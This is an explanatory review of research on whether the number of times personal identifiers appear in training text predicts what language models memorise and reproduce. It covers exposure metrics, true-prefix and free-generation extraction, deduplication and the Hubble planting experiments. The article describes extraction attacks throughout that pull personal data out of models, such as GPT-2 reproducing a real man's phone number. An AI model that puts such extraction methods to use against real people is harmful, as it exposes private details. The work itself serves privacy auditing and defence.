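# Does the frequency of personal data in training text predict what a language model memorises?

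## Counting personal identifiers and measuring memorisation

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from very large collections of text. Those collections contain personal data, such as names in news stories, phone numbers on business pages and email addresses in old mailing lists. A trained model sometimes outputs one of these details exactly as it appeared in the training text. Repetition is a plausible cause, since training on an address a thousand times gives a model far more opportunity to retain it than training on it once. If the number of occurrences reliably predicted which details a model will reproduce, anyone preparing a dataset could estimate the risk by counting. Whether the count predicts this depends a good deal on what one counts and how one tests the model.

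### Tokens, training and generation

A language model handles text as tokens, short units that may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. An unusual email address takes up several tokens. The model uses the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. For example, after "The dog barked at the", a model may assign a higher probability to "cat" than to "chair" or "moon" (Lemley and Cooper, 2026, *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*). Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole string.

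Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine these probabilities. The training program compares the model's predictions for a passage with the tokens that came next, and changes the weights slightly to make those tokens more probable. It measures the error as a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. The loss is near zero when that probability is near one, and large when it is tiny. The procedure doesn't distinguish a rule of grammar from somebody's phone number, because learning either one lowers the loss.

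Developers usually train language models in two stages. Pretraining is the first and larger run, on general text, much of it from the web. Fine-tuning is later training on a smaller dataset for a particular task, such as classifying hospital letters. An epoch is one complete pass over a dataset. Developers often run several, so the model trains on the same passage more than once.

A developer also needs a decoding rule to produce text from the finished model. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, so in principle the same prompt always gives the same output. Sampling draws the next token at random in proportion to each token's probability, so the output can differ from one run to the next. The same model can therefore output an identifier under one decoding rule but not under the other.

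### What counts as a personal identifier

Legal definitions of personal data are broad. Article 4 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, in *CHAPTER I General provisions*, defines it as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person", and lists names, identification numbers, location data and online identifiers as possible identifiers. The usual American term is personally identifiable information, or PII. *PII*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, collects several official definitions, one of which also covers medical, educational, financial and employment information that someone could link to an individual.

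*Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (Lukas, Salem and colleagues, 2023) uses the distinction between direct identifiers and quasi-identifiers, which is more useful for work on language models. A direct identifier is a piece of text that is enough to identify a person, such as a name, email address, phone number or ID number. A quasi-identifier identifies someone only in combination with others. The paper cites an estimate that gender, birth date and postal code together identify between 63% and 87% of the US population. Research on repetition deals mostly with direct identifiers, which are personal identifiers in the narrower sense. This sense excludes a diagnosis, although leaking a diagnosis may do more harm than leaking a name.

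Finding the identifiers is the first source of error in any count. A simple search can match email addresses and phone numbers because they follow patterns, but names do not, so researchers rely on tagging software that misses some of them. For clinical text, Lukas and colleagues cite a detection rate of 97% for names and 80% for care unit numbers. The count for a common name also combines many different people.

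### Four meanings of frequency

Suppose an invented address, mtolvanen82@example.org, occurs in three places in a training corpus. The first is the signature of an archived mailing-list message, where the address appears under the name Mira Tolvanen. The second is a forum post in which somebody recommends the address for spare parts without saying whose it is. The third is a copy of the mailing-list page on another website.

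| Unit | What it counts | Value for this address |
|---|---|---|
| Exact-string count | Occurrences of the exact address | 3 |
| Co-occurrence count | Occurrences near the owner's name | 2 |
| Share of the corpus | Occurrences relative to the size of the corpus | 3 per 100 billion tokens, in a corpus of that size |
| Presentations | Times the model trains on the address | 12, if training makes four passes |

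"Frequency" or "count" on its own means the exact-string count, which leaves out variants such as a version of the address that spells out "at" to evade spam programs. The co-occurrence count is more relevant to a prompt that asks for Mira Tolvanen's email address, because the forum post doesn't link the address to her name. The researcher chooses how close together the name and address must be to count as a co-occurrence.

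A passage's share of the corpus matters if other text dilutes the effect of each occurrence. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Hubble* by training models on 100 billion and 500 billion tokens with the same inserted passages. A passage that occurs three times in both corpora has one-fifth the share in the larger one.

The number of presentations is an item's count in the data multiplied by the number of passes over the data. Count and presentations are easy to confuse when comparing experiments. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, define frequency as the number of times an item appears in the fine-tuning data. They train for three epochs, so their highest frequency of 50 amounts to 150 presentations. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, instead use "dose", the number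 of times an item appears during training.

As the copied page shows, a total count can hide duplication. Removing duplicate pages before training would cut the exact-string count to two and the co-occurrence count to one. If the copy stays in, the model trains twice on the same signature followed by the same address, and once on the address after quite different words. Three unrelated passages containing the address would give the same exact-string count of three.

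### Measuring what the model retains

A model has memorised a specific training string when it retains the string beyond what it could predict without having trained on it. This excludes guesses from context, such as a work address easily inferred from a person's name and employer. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires a comparison with similar text from outside the training data before anyone claims memorisation.

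Privacy research is mainly about unintended memorisation, which is memorisation of content that isn't needed for the training task. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) applies the term in fine-tuning to identifiers that appear in the model's input but don't belong in its answer, such as a patient's name in a report that the model only has to classify.

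Nobody can find a stored address by looking through a model's weights, so researchers mostly rely on extraction, which means getting the model to output a training string. A successful extraction can be good evidence of memorisation, provided that guessing cannot explain it. But as Lemley and Cooper point out, a failure does not show that the string is absent from the weights. A different prompt or decoding rule might have produced it.

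Free generation tests what an attacker could extract without knowing anything about the training text. A researcher gives the model a neutral prompt or none at all, collects a large amount of output and searches it for identifiers from the training data. An address may be missing only because the model never generated a suitable context for it, so its absence is weak evidence that the model hasn't memorised it.

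The true-prefix test is more direct. The tester supplies the exact text that preceded an identifier in training and checks whether the model continues with the identifier. For the invented address, the prompt would be the end of the mailing-list message and the first lines of the signature. Szep and colleagues write the criterion as follows, where c is the prefix, s is the identifier, N is its length in tokens and f is the probability that the model assigns:

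s = arg max f(s′ | c), over all strings s′ of N tokens

In words, the identifier has to be the most probable continuation of its length. Comparing every possible string is impractical, so testers usually run greedy decoding and check the output for the identifier. *PrivacyGuard* (2025) calls the general form of this test discoverable extraction and describes it as the most widely used measure of memorisation. Details differ between studies. Noor and colleagues, for instance, count a success if the target appears anywhere in the output. The result can also depend on the prefix. The address mtolvanen82@example.org follows one prefix in the signature and another in the forum post, and a model might produce it after only one of them.

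Exposure picks up weaker traces, which never reach the output. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, introduced it for use with canaries, artificial records with a known secret that a researcher plants in the training data. Since the researcher drew the secret at random from a known set, it is possible to compute the model's probability for every candidate, sort the candidates and see where the true one stands:

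exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank)

A four-digit code has 10,000 candidates, and log₂(10,000) is 13.29. If the true code ranks first, the second term is log₂(1), which is zero, so exposure is at its maximum of 13.29. At rank 100, the second term is 6.64, so exposure is also 6.64. At rank 5,000, the middle of the list, exposure is 1, and it rises by one point each time the rank halves.

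The scale is based on how much the model reduces the number of guesses an attacker needs. Without the model, an attacker would need about 5,000 guesses on average to find the code. With the model's ranking and the true code at rank 100, the attacker needs 100, a fiftyfold reduction. The base-2 logarithm of 50 is 5.64, and Carlini and colleagues add one, giving a score of 6.64. Scores from different kinds of secret are not directly comparable, because the maximum grows with the number of candidates and is about 30 for a random nine-digit number.

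Even the maximum exposure does not guarantee that the model will output the code. Suppose that each digit is one token and that the true code, 4719, ranks first by a wide margin, with a probability of 9%. Codes beginning with 7 have a combined probability of 30%, spread evenly over a thousand codes, so each has 0.03%. No other first digit has more than 10% in total. Greedy decoding starts with 7, the most probable first digit, and so cannot produce 4719. The ranking also covers only four-digit codes, and the most probable continuation of "my code is" might not be a code.

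If the output were sampled instead, the code would have a 9% chance of appearing on each attempt and about an 85% chance of appearing at least once in 20 attempts. Some researchers include repeated attempts in their definition of extraction. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) describes a string as (n, p)-discoverable if the probability that it appears in at least one of n completions is p or more.

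Loss difference needs neither generation nor a list of candidates. It asks how much better the model predicts a string because the string was in the training data. The cleanest version compares models that trained with the string and models that trained without it. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) gives the formula for this counterfactual memorisation:

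mem(x) = average accuracy on x of models trained with x − average accuracy on x of models trained without x

The averages cover many training runs because two runs can differ by chance. If loss replaces accuracy, the order of subtraction is reversed because a lower loss is better. If training on an address raised its probability from one in a million to one in a thousand, its loss would fall by 6.9 (the natural logarithm of 1,000), but the model would still rarely output it.

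Training many large models is expensive, so researchers use cheaper methods. Wei and colleagues train matched models with and without the inserted text. Noor and colleagues use a single model and subtract its average loss on planted identifiers from its average loss on similar identifiers that they kept out of training. This comparison is less reliable when the two groups of identifiers are less closely matched.

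### Three senses of "reliable predictor"

The claim that frequency reliably predicts memorisation can mean that average leakage rises with the number of times an identifier appears in the training text. To check this, a researcher groups identifiers by count and calculates the share extracted in each group. For planted identifiers, a plot of those shares against the count is a dose-response curve.

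A more demanding claim is that the count predicts which identifiers leak. Two statistics are commonly used here. R² is the share of the variation in an outcome that a fitted predictor accounts for. It is 1 if the predictor fits every case exactly, and 0 if it does no better than assigning the average to every case. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen extracted identifier has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-extracted one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUROC is also used to test whether a model's scores separate training text from other text, which is a different question from which identifiers the model will output.

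The average leakage rate can rise steeply with an identifier's count even when the count is a weak predictor of which individual identifiers leak. In an invented example, a model leaks 10 of 1,000 addresses that occur once each and 10 of 100 addresses that occur ten times each. The leakage rate rises tenfold, from 1% to 10%, but the AUROC of the count is only 0.71, and its R² for whether an address leaks is about 0.04. An auditor who flagged every address in the repeated group would be wrong about 90 of them and would miss half of the leaks. A line through the two group averages, however, has an R² of exactly 1, because averaging has removed all the variation between individual addresses. Interpreting an R² therefore requires knowing whether its data points are individuals or groups.

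The third sense is that the count at which leakage begins on one model would also hold for another. A developer would need this to justify a rule such as deleting every address that occurs ten times or more. Noor and colleagues define one such threshold as the lowest tested frequency at which the model reveals at least half of the planted identifiers. They test frequencies of 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50, so a threshold of 10 would mean that the model first revealed half of them at some frequency above 5 and no higher than 10. When a threshold is applied to another model, it again matters whether it is a count or a share of the corpus. Ten occurrences in a corpus of 100 billion tokens are the same share as fifty in a corpus of 500 billion, so a rule stated as a count would delete different addresses from a rule stated as a share.

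## Studies of text that is naturally duplicated in training data

Researchers widely accept that repetition increases memorisation. *FictionalQA* (2025), which introduces a dataset for studying how models memorise text and learn facts, calls this the "most widely corroborated result" in the literature. Much of the evidence comes from natural duplicates, passages that occur more than once in a training corpus because websites copy articles, licences and advertisements from one another. Researchers group these passages by how many times they occur and compare how often a trained model outputs passages from each group. Models nearly always output the more duplicated passages more often. The studies disagree about how steeply this rate rises with duplication, and most measured ordinary text rather than personal identifiers.

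### Links and contact details in GPT-2

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) ran a small test of how naturally occurring repetition affects memorisation in GPT-2. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on web pages, including one on Pastebin, a text-sharing site, that listed links to Reddit discussions. Some links appeared on the page a handful of times, and one appeared 359 times. Every link began the same way and ended with a six-character code and a title. The researchers gave GPT-2 the shared beginning, sampled 10,000 continuations and checked which links it reproduced exactly.

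They listed results for 13 links. The largest version of GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters (weights), produced all ten links that occurred 33 times or more and none of the three that occurred 17 times or fewer. The count therefore perfectly separated the links this version produced from those it did not, with an AUROC of 1. The version with 345 million parameters produced only four links, including those with 56 and 64 copies but not those with 72 and 76, which lowers the AUROC to 0.89. The smallest version produced none, even though one link had 359 copies.

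The researchers then made the test easier by supplying the six-character code and searching more thoroughly for probable continuations. The middle-sized model produced four more links, including one with 35 copies, but still missed the link with 72. Thirteen links from one page are too few to establish a general threshold, and 33 copies were enough only for the largest model.

The same project found personal data that was much rarer. GPT-2 reproduced one man's work address, email address, phone number and fax number, which Wallace, Tramèr and colleagues found on only six web pages (*Does GPT-2 know your phone number?*, 2021). It also reproduced the usernames of six people from a chat log that appeared in a single training document. These figures count web pages and documents, not occurrences of the exact string. A chat log prints a username beside each message, so one document can contain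 the same username many times. The lowest exact count among the random strings the researchers listed was ten, for an 87-character string that occurred in only one document.

These cases show that personal details can leak even when they appear on only a few pages. They don't give a leakage rate, because the researchers found them by searching the model's output, and nobody counted the people whose details were also on six pages but which the model never output.

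### Free generation and the superlinear curve

Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, studied strings across the whole range of duplicate counts. They used existing models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, trained on web pages from either OpenWebText (39 gigabytes) or C4 (750 gigabytes). They counted the exact copies of each string in the training data, usually using strings of 100 characters, which is longer than most email addresses. They then generated a large amount of text without a prompt and recorded how often strings with each number of copies appeared.

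Kandpal and colleagues then scaled the results to an amount of generated text equal to the training set. At that scale, a model that had memorised its training data perfectly and only reproduced random pieces of it would generate a string that appears once in the training data once on average, and a string that appears ten times ten times. Real models generated strings far less often than this, especially strings with few copies. On average, they generated a string with ten copies about 1,000 times as often as a string with one copy. The researchers call this relationship superlinear because output grows faster than in proportion to the number of copies. They found the same pattern with different string lengths, model sizes and sampling methods.

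Even after a thousandfold rise, a string with ten copies may not be memorised, because the rise starts from a very low rate. Suppose a model generated a single-copy string once in a thousand training sets' worth of text. It would then generate a ten-copy string about once per training set's worth, whereas a model with perfect memorisation would generate it ten times.

The same study tested whether an attacker could tell which pieces of generated text the model had copied from its training data. The attacker used one of three scores, such as how much more probable the text is under the target model than under another model. For strings that occurred once in the training data, all three scores had an AUROC close to 0.5, which is chance level. For heavily duplicated strings, the AUROC reached 0.90. The single-copy strings were still at some risk. When the threshold was set so that only 0.1%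 of newly composed text was wrongly flagged, the best score caught about 10% of the single-copy strings, a hundred times as many as random flagging would.

### Prompting with the true prefix

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, replaced free generation with the true-prefix test. They ran it on the GPT-Neo models, which have 125 million to 6 billion parameters and were trained on the Pile, a public 825-gigabyte dataset.

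The researchers drew 1,000 passages from each of many narrow ranges of repetition counts, because an ordinary random sample would have contained very few highly repeated passages. For example, they drew 1,000 that occurred between 6 and 8 times and 1,000 that occurred between 724 and 861 times. They repeated this for ten passage lengths, from 50 to 500 tokens. The model received everything except the last 50 tokens and continued by greedy decoding. A passage counted as extracted only if all 50 tokens matched.

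The share of passages extracted rose log-linearly with the count, so multiplying the count by a fixed factor added about the same number of percentage points each time. Model size and prompt length followed the same pattern. A tenfold increase in model size raised the share by 19 percentage points. For the largest model, the share rose from 33% with 50 tokens of prompt to 65% with 450 tokens. The fit for model size has an R² of 99.8%, but its data points are averages for four models, not individual passages.

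The models failed to reproduce many of the passages that occurred often. Given a 150-token prompt, the 2.7-billion-parameter model completed only 53.6% of the passages that occurred 100 times. Percentages from this sample are much higher than the rate for the Pile as a whole, because the sample deliberately favoured repeated text. From a separate random sample, Carlini and colleagues estimated that the largest model could reproduce at least 1% of the Pile that the largest GPT-2 could not.

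GPT-2 was trained on a different collection of text, so it served as a check on whether a model could complete the selected passages by guessing. It completed about 6% of them, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. Guessing therefore explains only a small part of GPT-Neo's success. Many of the passages GPT-2 completed were number sequences, repeated tokens or common phrases, and a few probably came from text that both collections contained.

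The trend was less regular in other models. T5 is a family of Google models that learn to fill in missing words, so the researchers tested whether it could restore every deleted token in a passage. T5 did better on passages that occurred 138 to 158 times than on those that occurred 159 to 196 times, and the difference was too large to be chance. Most passages in the lower range were mainly spaces and other blank characters, which are easy to predict.

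A further comparison used OPT, a family of models whose training data partly overlapped with the Pile. An OPT model with 66 billion parameters reproduced a smaller share of the Pile than the GPT-Neo model with 125 million. OPT's developers had removed duplicates and left out parts of the Pile, so a passage could appear a different number of times in OPT's training data than in the Pile. The researchers could not tell whether careful data preparation or the change in content explained the result.

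### Names in court cases, emails and reviews

Lukas and colleagues applied the grouping method to personal identifiers. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, emails from the energy company Enron, and Yelp reviews of healthcare facilities. They generated about 4 million tokens from each model without a prompt and used tagging software to find identifiers in the output. The original GPT-2 could already produce some names, so they excluded every identifier that appeared in a separate sample of 13 million tokens from it.

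They then grouped the remaining identifiers by how many times each occurred and calculated how often the models generated those in each group. On all three datasets, leakage rose linearly with the number of occurrences, so identifiers that occurred twice as often leaked about twice as often on average. They wrote that duplication "strongly predicts leakage". Some identifiers that occurred only once also leaked. On the court data, the second-largest GPT-2 produced 23% of the identifiers the researchers were looking for, and about 30% of the identifiers it generated were from the training set.

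When the researchers trained with DP-SGD, which limits each example's influence and adds noise, leakage was about ten times lower for identifiers with the same number of occurrences. Identifiers that occurred only once never appeared in the output. Predicting a leakage rate from a count therefore requires knowing how the developer trained the model.

### Linear and superlinear growth compared

A power law makes it possible to compare the two results from free generation:

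rate = a × count^b

Here a sets the overall level, and the exponent b sets how steeply the rate rises with the count. If multiplying the count by 10 multiplies the rate by 1,000, then 10^b = 1,000 and b is 3. In a linear relationship, b is 1.

| Study | What it measures | Shape | Effect of doubling the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kandpal and colleagues | How often a 100-character string appears in free generation | Exponent near 3 between one and ten copies | Multiplies the rate by about 8 |
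| Lukas and colleagues | How often a personal identifier appears in free generation | Exponent near 1 | Multiplies the rate by about 2 |
| Carlini and colleagues | Share of passages that the model completes from the true prefix | Log-linear | Adds a fixed number of percentage points |

The difference matters when deciding how much repetition to remove. Reducing an item from ten copies to five would cut its output to about an eighth on the first curve, but only to half on the second. On the log-linear curve, the same reduction would lower the extracted share by as many percentage points as going from 800 copies to 400.

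The log-linear result is compatible with both of the others because it describes a different quantity, the share of passages that pass the greedy test. That share can't exceed 100%, and extra copies of a passage that already passes don't raise it. They can still increase how often the model produces that passage in free generation.

The conflict between the linear and superlinear results is harder to resolve. Lukas and colleagues point out that they studied personal identifiers in fine-tuned models, while Kandpal and colleagues studied arbitrary strings in models trained from scratch. Lukas and colleagues leave open which of these differences matters. The greater length of the strings probably doesn't explain the conflict on its own, since the superlinear curve kept nearly the same shape when Kandpal and colleagues changed the string length.

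The linear result may also partly reflect how common each name is. A model that has learned the relative frequency of names in court cases will generate one judge's name twice as often as another's if it occurs twice as often, whether or not the model has memorised any passage about either judge. Kandpal and colleagues describe such proportional output as expected of a well-calibrated model. Generating a real name from private data is still a leak, but it reveals less than reproducing the sentence that links the name to a court case.

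### What removing duplicates does

Studies of deduplication, the removal of repeated text before training, come closer to an experiment because they change the data. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) trained three models with 1.5 billion parameters, one on the original C4 dataset, one on C4 after removing documents nearly the same as another document, and one on C4 after removing repeated strings of at least 50 tokens. C4 contained a lot of repeated text even though its creators had already tried to remove duplicates. One 61-word sentence about wedding design occurred 61,036 times.

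Lee et al. (2022) trained language models on three versions of a dataset, generated 100,000 samples from each model without a prompt, and measured the share of the output that belonged to a 50-token string copied from the training data. After one pass over the data, the share was 1.93% for the original version, 0.19% for the version without near-duplicate documents and 0.14% for the version without repeated strings. Deduplication did not make the models worse at predicting ordinary text.

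Kandpal and colleagues later tested the first and third of these models with a different measure. In a million samples from each, the model trained on the original data produced 1,427,212 distinct 400-character strings from its training set, and the one trained on deduplicated data produced 68,090, about 21 times fewer.

Carlini and colleagues tested the same family of models on passages grouped by how many times they appeared in the original C4. Removing repeated strings lowered the share memorised from 3.6% to 1.2% for passages with fewer than 35 copies, but it did not help for passages with more than about 100. The researchers suspect that the software missed some copies, since any practical definition of a duplicate leaves some out.

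Near-copies are a likely reason why counts of exact duplicates don't fully predict memorisation. In *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024), researchers planted ten slightly different versions of a passage in the training data, then tested whether they could detect that the model had trained on it. Replacing four tokens in each version reduced the AUROC only from 0.90 to 0.87. A count of exact duplicates would miss these versions, although together they had almost the same effect as exact copies.

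These results do not show what happens when someone reduces the number of times a single email address appears in the training data. Lee and colleagues did not separate phone numbers and other sensitive data from harmless text. Their string-matching method also ignores repeated strings shorter than 50 tokens, and almost every personal identifier is shorter than that. If an address occurs in fifty unrelated pages, the method leaves all fifty occurrences in place.

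### Repetition and predictability

All these curves are group averages, which can hide variation between individual identifiers. Lukas and colleagues found a sign of this when they compared the identifiers that different models leaked. A few of the most duplicated ones leaked from almost every model, but there was little other overlap. Some of that variation may be chance, since each model generated only a limited sample, and the models also differed in size and training method.

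In the more recent *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) score individual passages with a classifier that uses duplicate counts and a measure of how far the text compresses. They report AUROCs ranging from about 0.66 on web text to 0.96 on chat logs.

A second problem is that highly repeated text differs from rare text in more than its count. Lee and colleagues observed that much of the near-duplicate text in C4 came from computer-generated templates, such as flight advertisements that differed only in the cities and dates. A model can learn the fixed part of a template from thousands of slightly different pages. Text in a high-count group may therefore be easier to complete for reasons other than how often that exact text appears.

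Carlini and colleagues published examples in which the largest GPT-Neo model correctly completed rare text but failed on common text. It completed a list of numbered labels from computer code that occurred only twice in the training data, because each label followed from the one before. It also completed a job advertisement that occurred three times, in which a rare opening led into a standard statement on equal opportunities. It failed on a software licence that occurred 5,526 times, because it wrote the slashes that mark comments differently.

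The model also failed to reproduce a catalogue record for the painter J. M. W. Turner, which occurred 3,030 times. It got the surname and gender right but gave the record's ID number as 604 instead of 558. This kind of error matters for personal data because names and numbers are often the parts of a template that change between copies, so a model can reproduce the surrounding text accurately and still get the identifier wrong.

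Another result suggests that repetition does not explain the whole slope. Kandpal and colleagues found that, for their smallest model, doubling the number of passes over the data raised output about threefold at every count. Doubling a string's count also doubles its presentations in training, but the exponent of 3 implies that output then rises eightfold. The gap could mean that strings with more copies are also easier to learn, or it could arise because an extra pass strengthens every competing string at the same time and comes later in training. Studies of natural duplicates cannot show which explanation is right, because nobody assigned the counts at random.

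## Experiments that plant personal data during pretraining

Planting text in the training data lets a researcher control how often each item appears, which removes the main weakness of studying natural duplicates. The researcher invents a set of records, decides at random how many copies of each to insert, trains a model on the resulting data and tests whether it reproduces them. Because the counts are random, records with 256 copies are, on average, no simpler or more formulaic than records with one. If the model reproduces the 256-copy records more often, and each group is large enough to rule out chance, the extra copies caused the difference.

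Random assignment also provides a control group, the records with zero copies. The model never trains on those, so any details it gets right about them are guesses.

### Canaries and real secrets

The method goes back to *The Secret Sharer*, in which Carlini and colleagues introduced canaries. They worked mostly with small recurrent networks, an older type of language model. They trained one, with about 600,000 weights, on 5 megabytes of financial news plus a single added sentence containing a Social Security number. Given the start of that sentence and the first two to four digits, the network completed the number.

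Training passed over the data repeatedly, so the model processed even a single copy many times. In a run on a tenth of the same news text, the exposure of a random nine-digit canary rose from 3 after the first pass to 8 after the third.

Exposure also rose with the number of copies, but at very different rates in different models. In a network that translated English into Vietnamese, one copy made the canary about 1,000 times as likely as a random alternative, and four copies were enough for complete memorisation. In Smart Compose, Google's system for suggesting how to finish a sentence in an email, a canary with 10,000 copies was also only about 1,000 times as likely, and the researchers could not extract it. They attribute the low exposure to the size of the training set, which had over a billion sequences, compared with 100,000 sentence pairs for the translation network. The comparison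 is rough because one canary was made of digits and the other of words.

To check that memorisation wasn't limited to artificial secrets, Carlini and colleagues used the Enron emails, which contain real Social Security and credit card numbers. They trained a separate network on the emails of each person who had sent at least one such number. They tested ten secrets and extracted two credit card numbers and one Social Security number. The other seven secrets had exposures between 10 and 36, far above the 1 that is typical for a number that wasn't in the training data. The results show that real secrets are at risk, but not how the risk depends on frequency, because the researchers did not report how often each secret occurred in the emails.

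Training settings greatly affected exposure even in these small experiments. In one set of networks, each trained on a single copy of the canary, average exposure rose from 4.3 to 23.2 when the researchers increased the batch size (the number of examples processed before each weight update) from 16 to 1,024. The networks predicted ordinary text about equally well. DP-SGD reduced exposure from 31 to about 3 or less.

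### The design of Hubble

Wei and colleagues applied the method to pretraining on a much larger scale. Their main experiment trained eight models, one for each combination of two model sizes (1 billion and 8 billion parameters), two corpus sizes (100 billion and 500 billion tokens) and two versions of the data (with and without planted text). The ordinary text is a filtered collection of web pages. The smaller corpus is the first part of the larger one, so the kind of text differs little between them. Training made one pass over each corpus, so the number of times a text appears in the corpus is also the number of times the model was trained on it.

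The planted text includes book passages, test questions, chat logs, court cases and biographies. For most kinds of text, the researchers assigned each item at random to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They put fewer items in the high-count groups, with about ten single-copy items for every item with 256 copies. The copies total 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one. They inserted each copy as a complete document between two ordinary web pages.

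The number of times a text was planted is an accurate count only if the text doesn't occur elsewhere in the corpus. The researchers therefore searched the web pages for matches with the planted text and removed 7,540 documents. For long items such as biographies, they looked for long stretches of matching text, so a name or city from a biography could still appear on other pages.

Most of the evidence about personal identifiers comes from the biographies, which describe invented people. Wei and colleagues say that each biography has nine attributes, but the template has eight slots: name, nationality, birthplace, university, birth date, email address, occupation and a UUID, a random 32-character code of the kind software assigns to records. One biography describes Dora Sloan, an American diver born in Phoenix, Arizona, in 1968. To make the people plausible, the researchers chose names, birthplaces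 and universities that suited each person's nationality.

They tested the models in two ways. In the choice test, the model receives ten possible answers (15 for email addresses), and the one with the lowest loss counts as its answer. Random guessing would succeed about 10% of the time. In the generation test, the model has to write the detail itself. This was harder, and it is closer to what an attacker without a list of candidates would face.

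### The effect of repetition

A simple measure of the effect of repetition is how well loss separates planted biographies from the zero-copy group, which the model never trained on. The table gives the AUROC for the two models trained on 500 billion tokens. AUROC is the probability that a planted biography has a lower loss than a zero-copy one.

| Copies of the biography | 1-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
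|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Because the counts were random, repetition caused the rise down each column. A single copy barely raised either model's scores above chance. As a check, Wei and colleagues ran the same test on an 8-billion-parameter model that had not trained on any of the biographies, and its scores stayed between 0.49 and 0.52 for every group.

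The effect of repetition depends on what the researchers planted. With 16 copies, the 8-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.73 for passages from little-read books, compared with 0.90 for biographies.

The number of copies needed to see an effect also depends on the test. When the researchers planted passages from Wikipedia, four copies had a clear effect on the loss of the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller corpus, but its ability to reproduce the passages word for word began to improve only at 16. The AUROCs in the table are based on loss, so they are not extraction rates.

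### The same count in a larger corpus

In the models trained on the larger corpus of 500 billion tokens, memorisation rose more slowly with the number of copies for nearly every kind of planted text. Wei and colleagues call this effect dilution.

Take a biography with 16 copies. Its share of each corpus is the count divided by the corpus size:

16 ÷ 100 billion = 16 copies per 100 billion tokens

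16 ÷ 500 billion = 3.2 copies per 100 billion tokens

In the smaller corpus, the model trains on the biography once every 6.25 billion tokens on average, or about once every 3,000 changes to its weights. In the larger one, the average gap is 31.25 billion tokens, or about 15,000 changes. Each of those changes fits the model to other text and can weaken what it retained from the last copy. The larger corpus would need 80 copies of the biography for it to make up the same share of the text.

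Wei and colleagues conclude that the risk depends on how frequent an item is relative to the size of the corpus. Their results show that the raw count is not enough to predict the risk. They don't establish that equal shares produce equal memorisation, because no two groups have the same share: each count is four times the previous one, while the larger corpus is five times the size of the smaller. The closest matches pair one count in the smaller corpus with the next count up in the larger one. For example, four copies in the smaller corpus are 4 per 100 billion, and 16 copies in the larger one are 3.2 per 100 billion.

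Because of dilution, a limit on copies chosen for a corpus of 100 billion tokens could also be too strict for a corpus of 500 billion.

### Model size

Larger models memorised at lower counts. In the table, the 8-billion-parameter model reached an AUROC of 0.90 with 16 copies, while the 1-billion-parameter model needed 64 copies to reach a similar level. Increasing the parameters eightfold had roughly the same effect as quadrupling the copies, at least in this range. At 256 copies, both models separated the two groups perfectly.

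The shape of the network had a smaller effect. Wei and colleagues trained models with 8, 16 and 32 layers, adjusting their width to keep the number of parameters about the same. The deeper models memorised slightly more.

### When the copies appear

For the next experiment, the researchers trained six more models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. They inserted the planted text only during one half or one quarter of training and kept each item's total count the same.

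When all the copies appeared in the first quarter of training, the finished model showed no memorisation of them. The model memorised more when they all appeared in the last quarter than when they were spread over the whole of training. The difference between the first-quarter and last-quarter models comes from timing, because the copies were equally close together in both. Closer spacing might itself increase memorisation, so it could explain some of the difference between the last-quarter model and the one with spread-out copies.

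The researchers also tested versions of the models saved every 2,000 training steps. For items with 256 copies, memorisation rose while the copies were appearing, peaked once the last one had appeared, and then declined. Carlini and colleagues had found the same pattern on a small scale. Their canary's exposure jumped each time the network trained on it and tended to fall until the next time.

Wei and colleagues recommend putting sensitive data early in training. But they reduced the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights, during every run, and other experiments have found that timing effects can reverse under a different schedule. A count taken from the finished dataset doesn't show the order in which the model was trained on the text. An address that occurs 256 times could leave no detectable trace or a strong one, depending on when those copies appear in training.

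### What the attacker already has

Wei and colleagues also used the biographies to vary how much an attacker knows about the target. The table illustrates their four prompts with an attempt to find out where Dora Sloan went to university.

| Information the attacker has | Prompt | Possible tests |
|---|---|---|
| Every other detail | The whole biography with the university missing | Choice |
| Everything before the missing detail | Her name, nationality and birthplace, worded as in training | Choice or generation |
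| Name and nationality | The opening sentence, then the start of the sentence about her university | Choice or generation |
| Name only | The start of the sentence about her university | Choice or generation |

With the fullest prompts, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens was close to 100% accurate on biographies with 16 copies in the training data. With only the name, it was much less accurate. The fullest prompts are versions of the true-prefix test, and they overstate the danger from a stranger, who would rarely have the rest of the document. Accuracy was also close to 100% at 16 copies for the court cases, which describe real people, but the researchers could use only the second of the four prompts on them.

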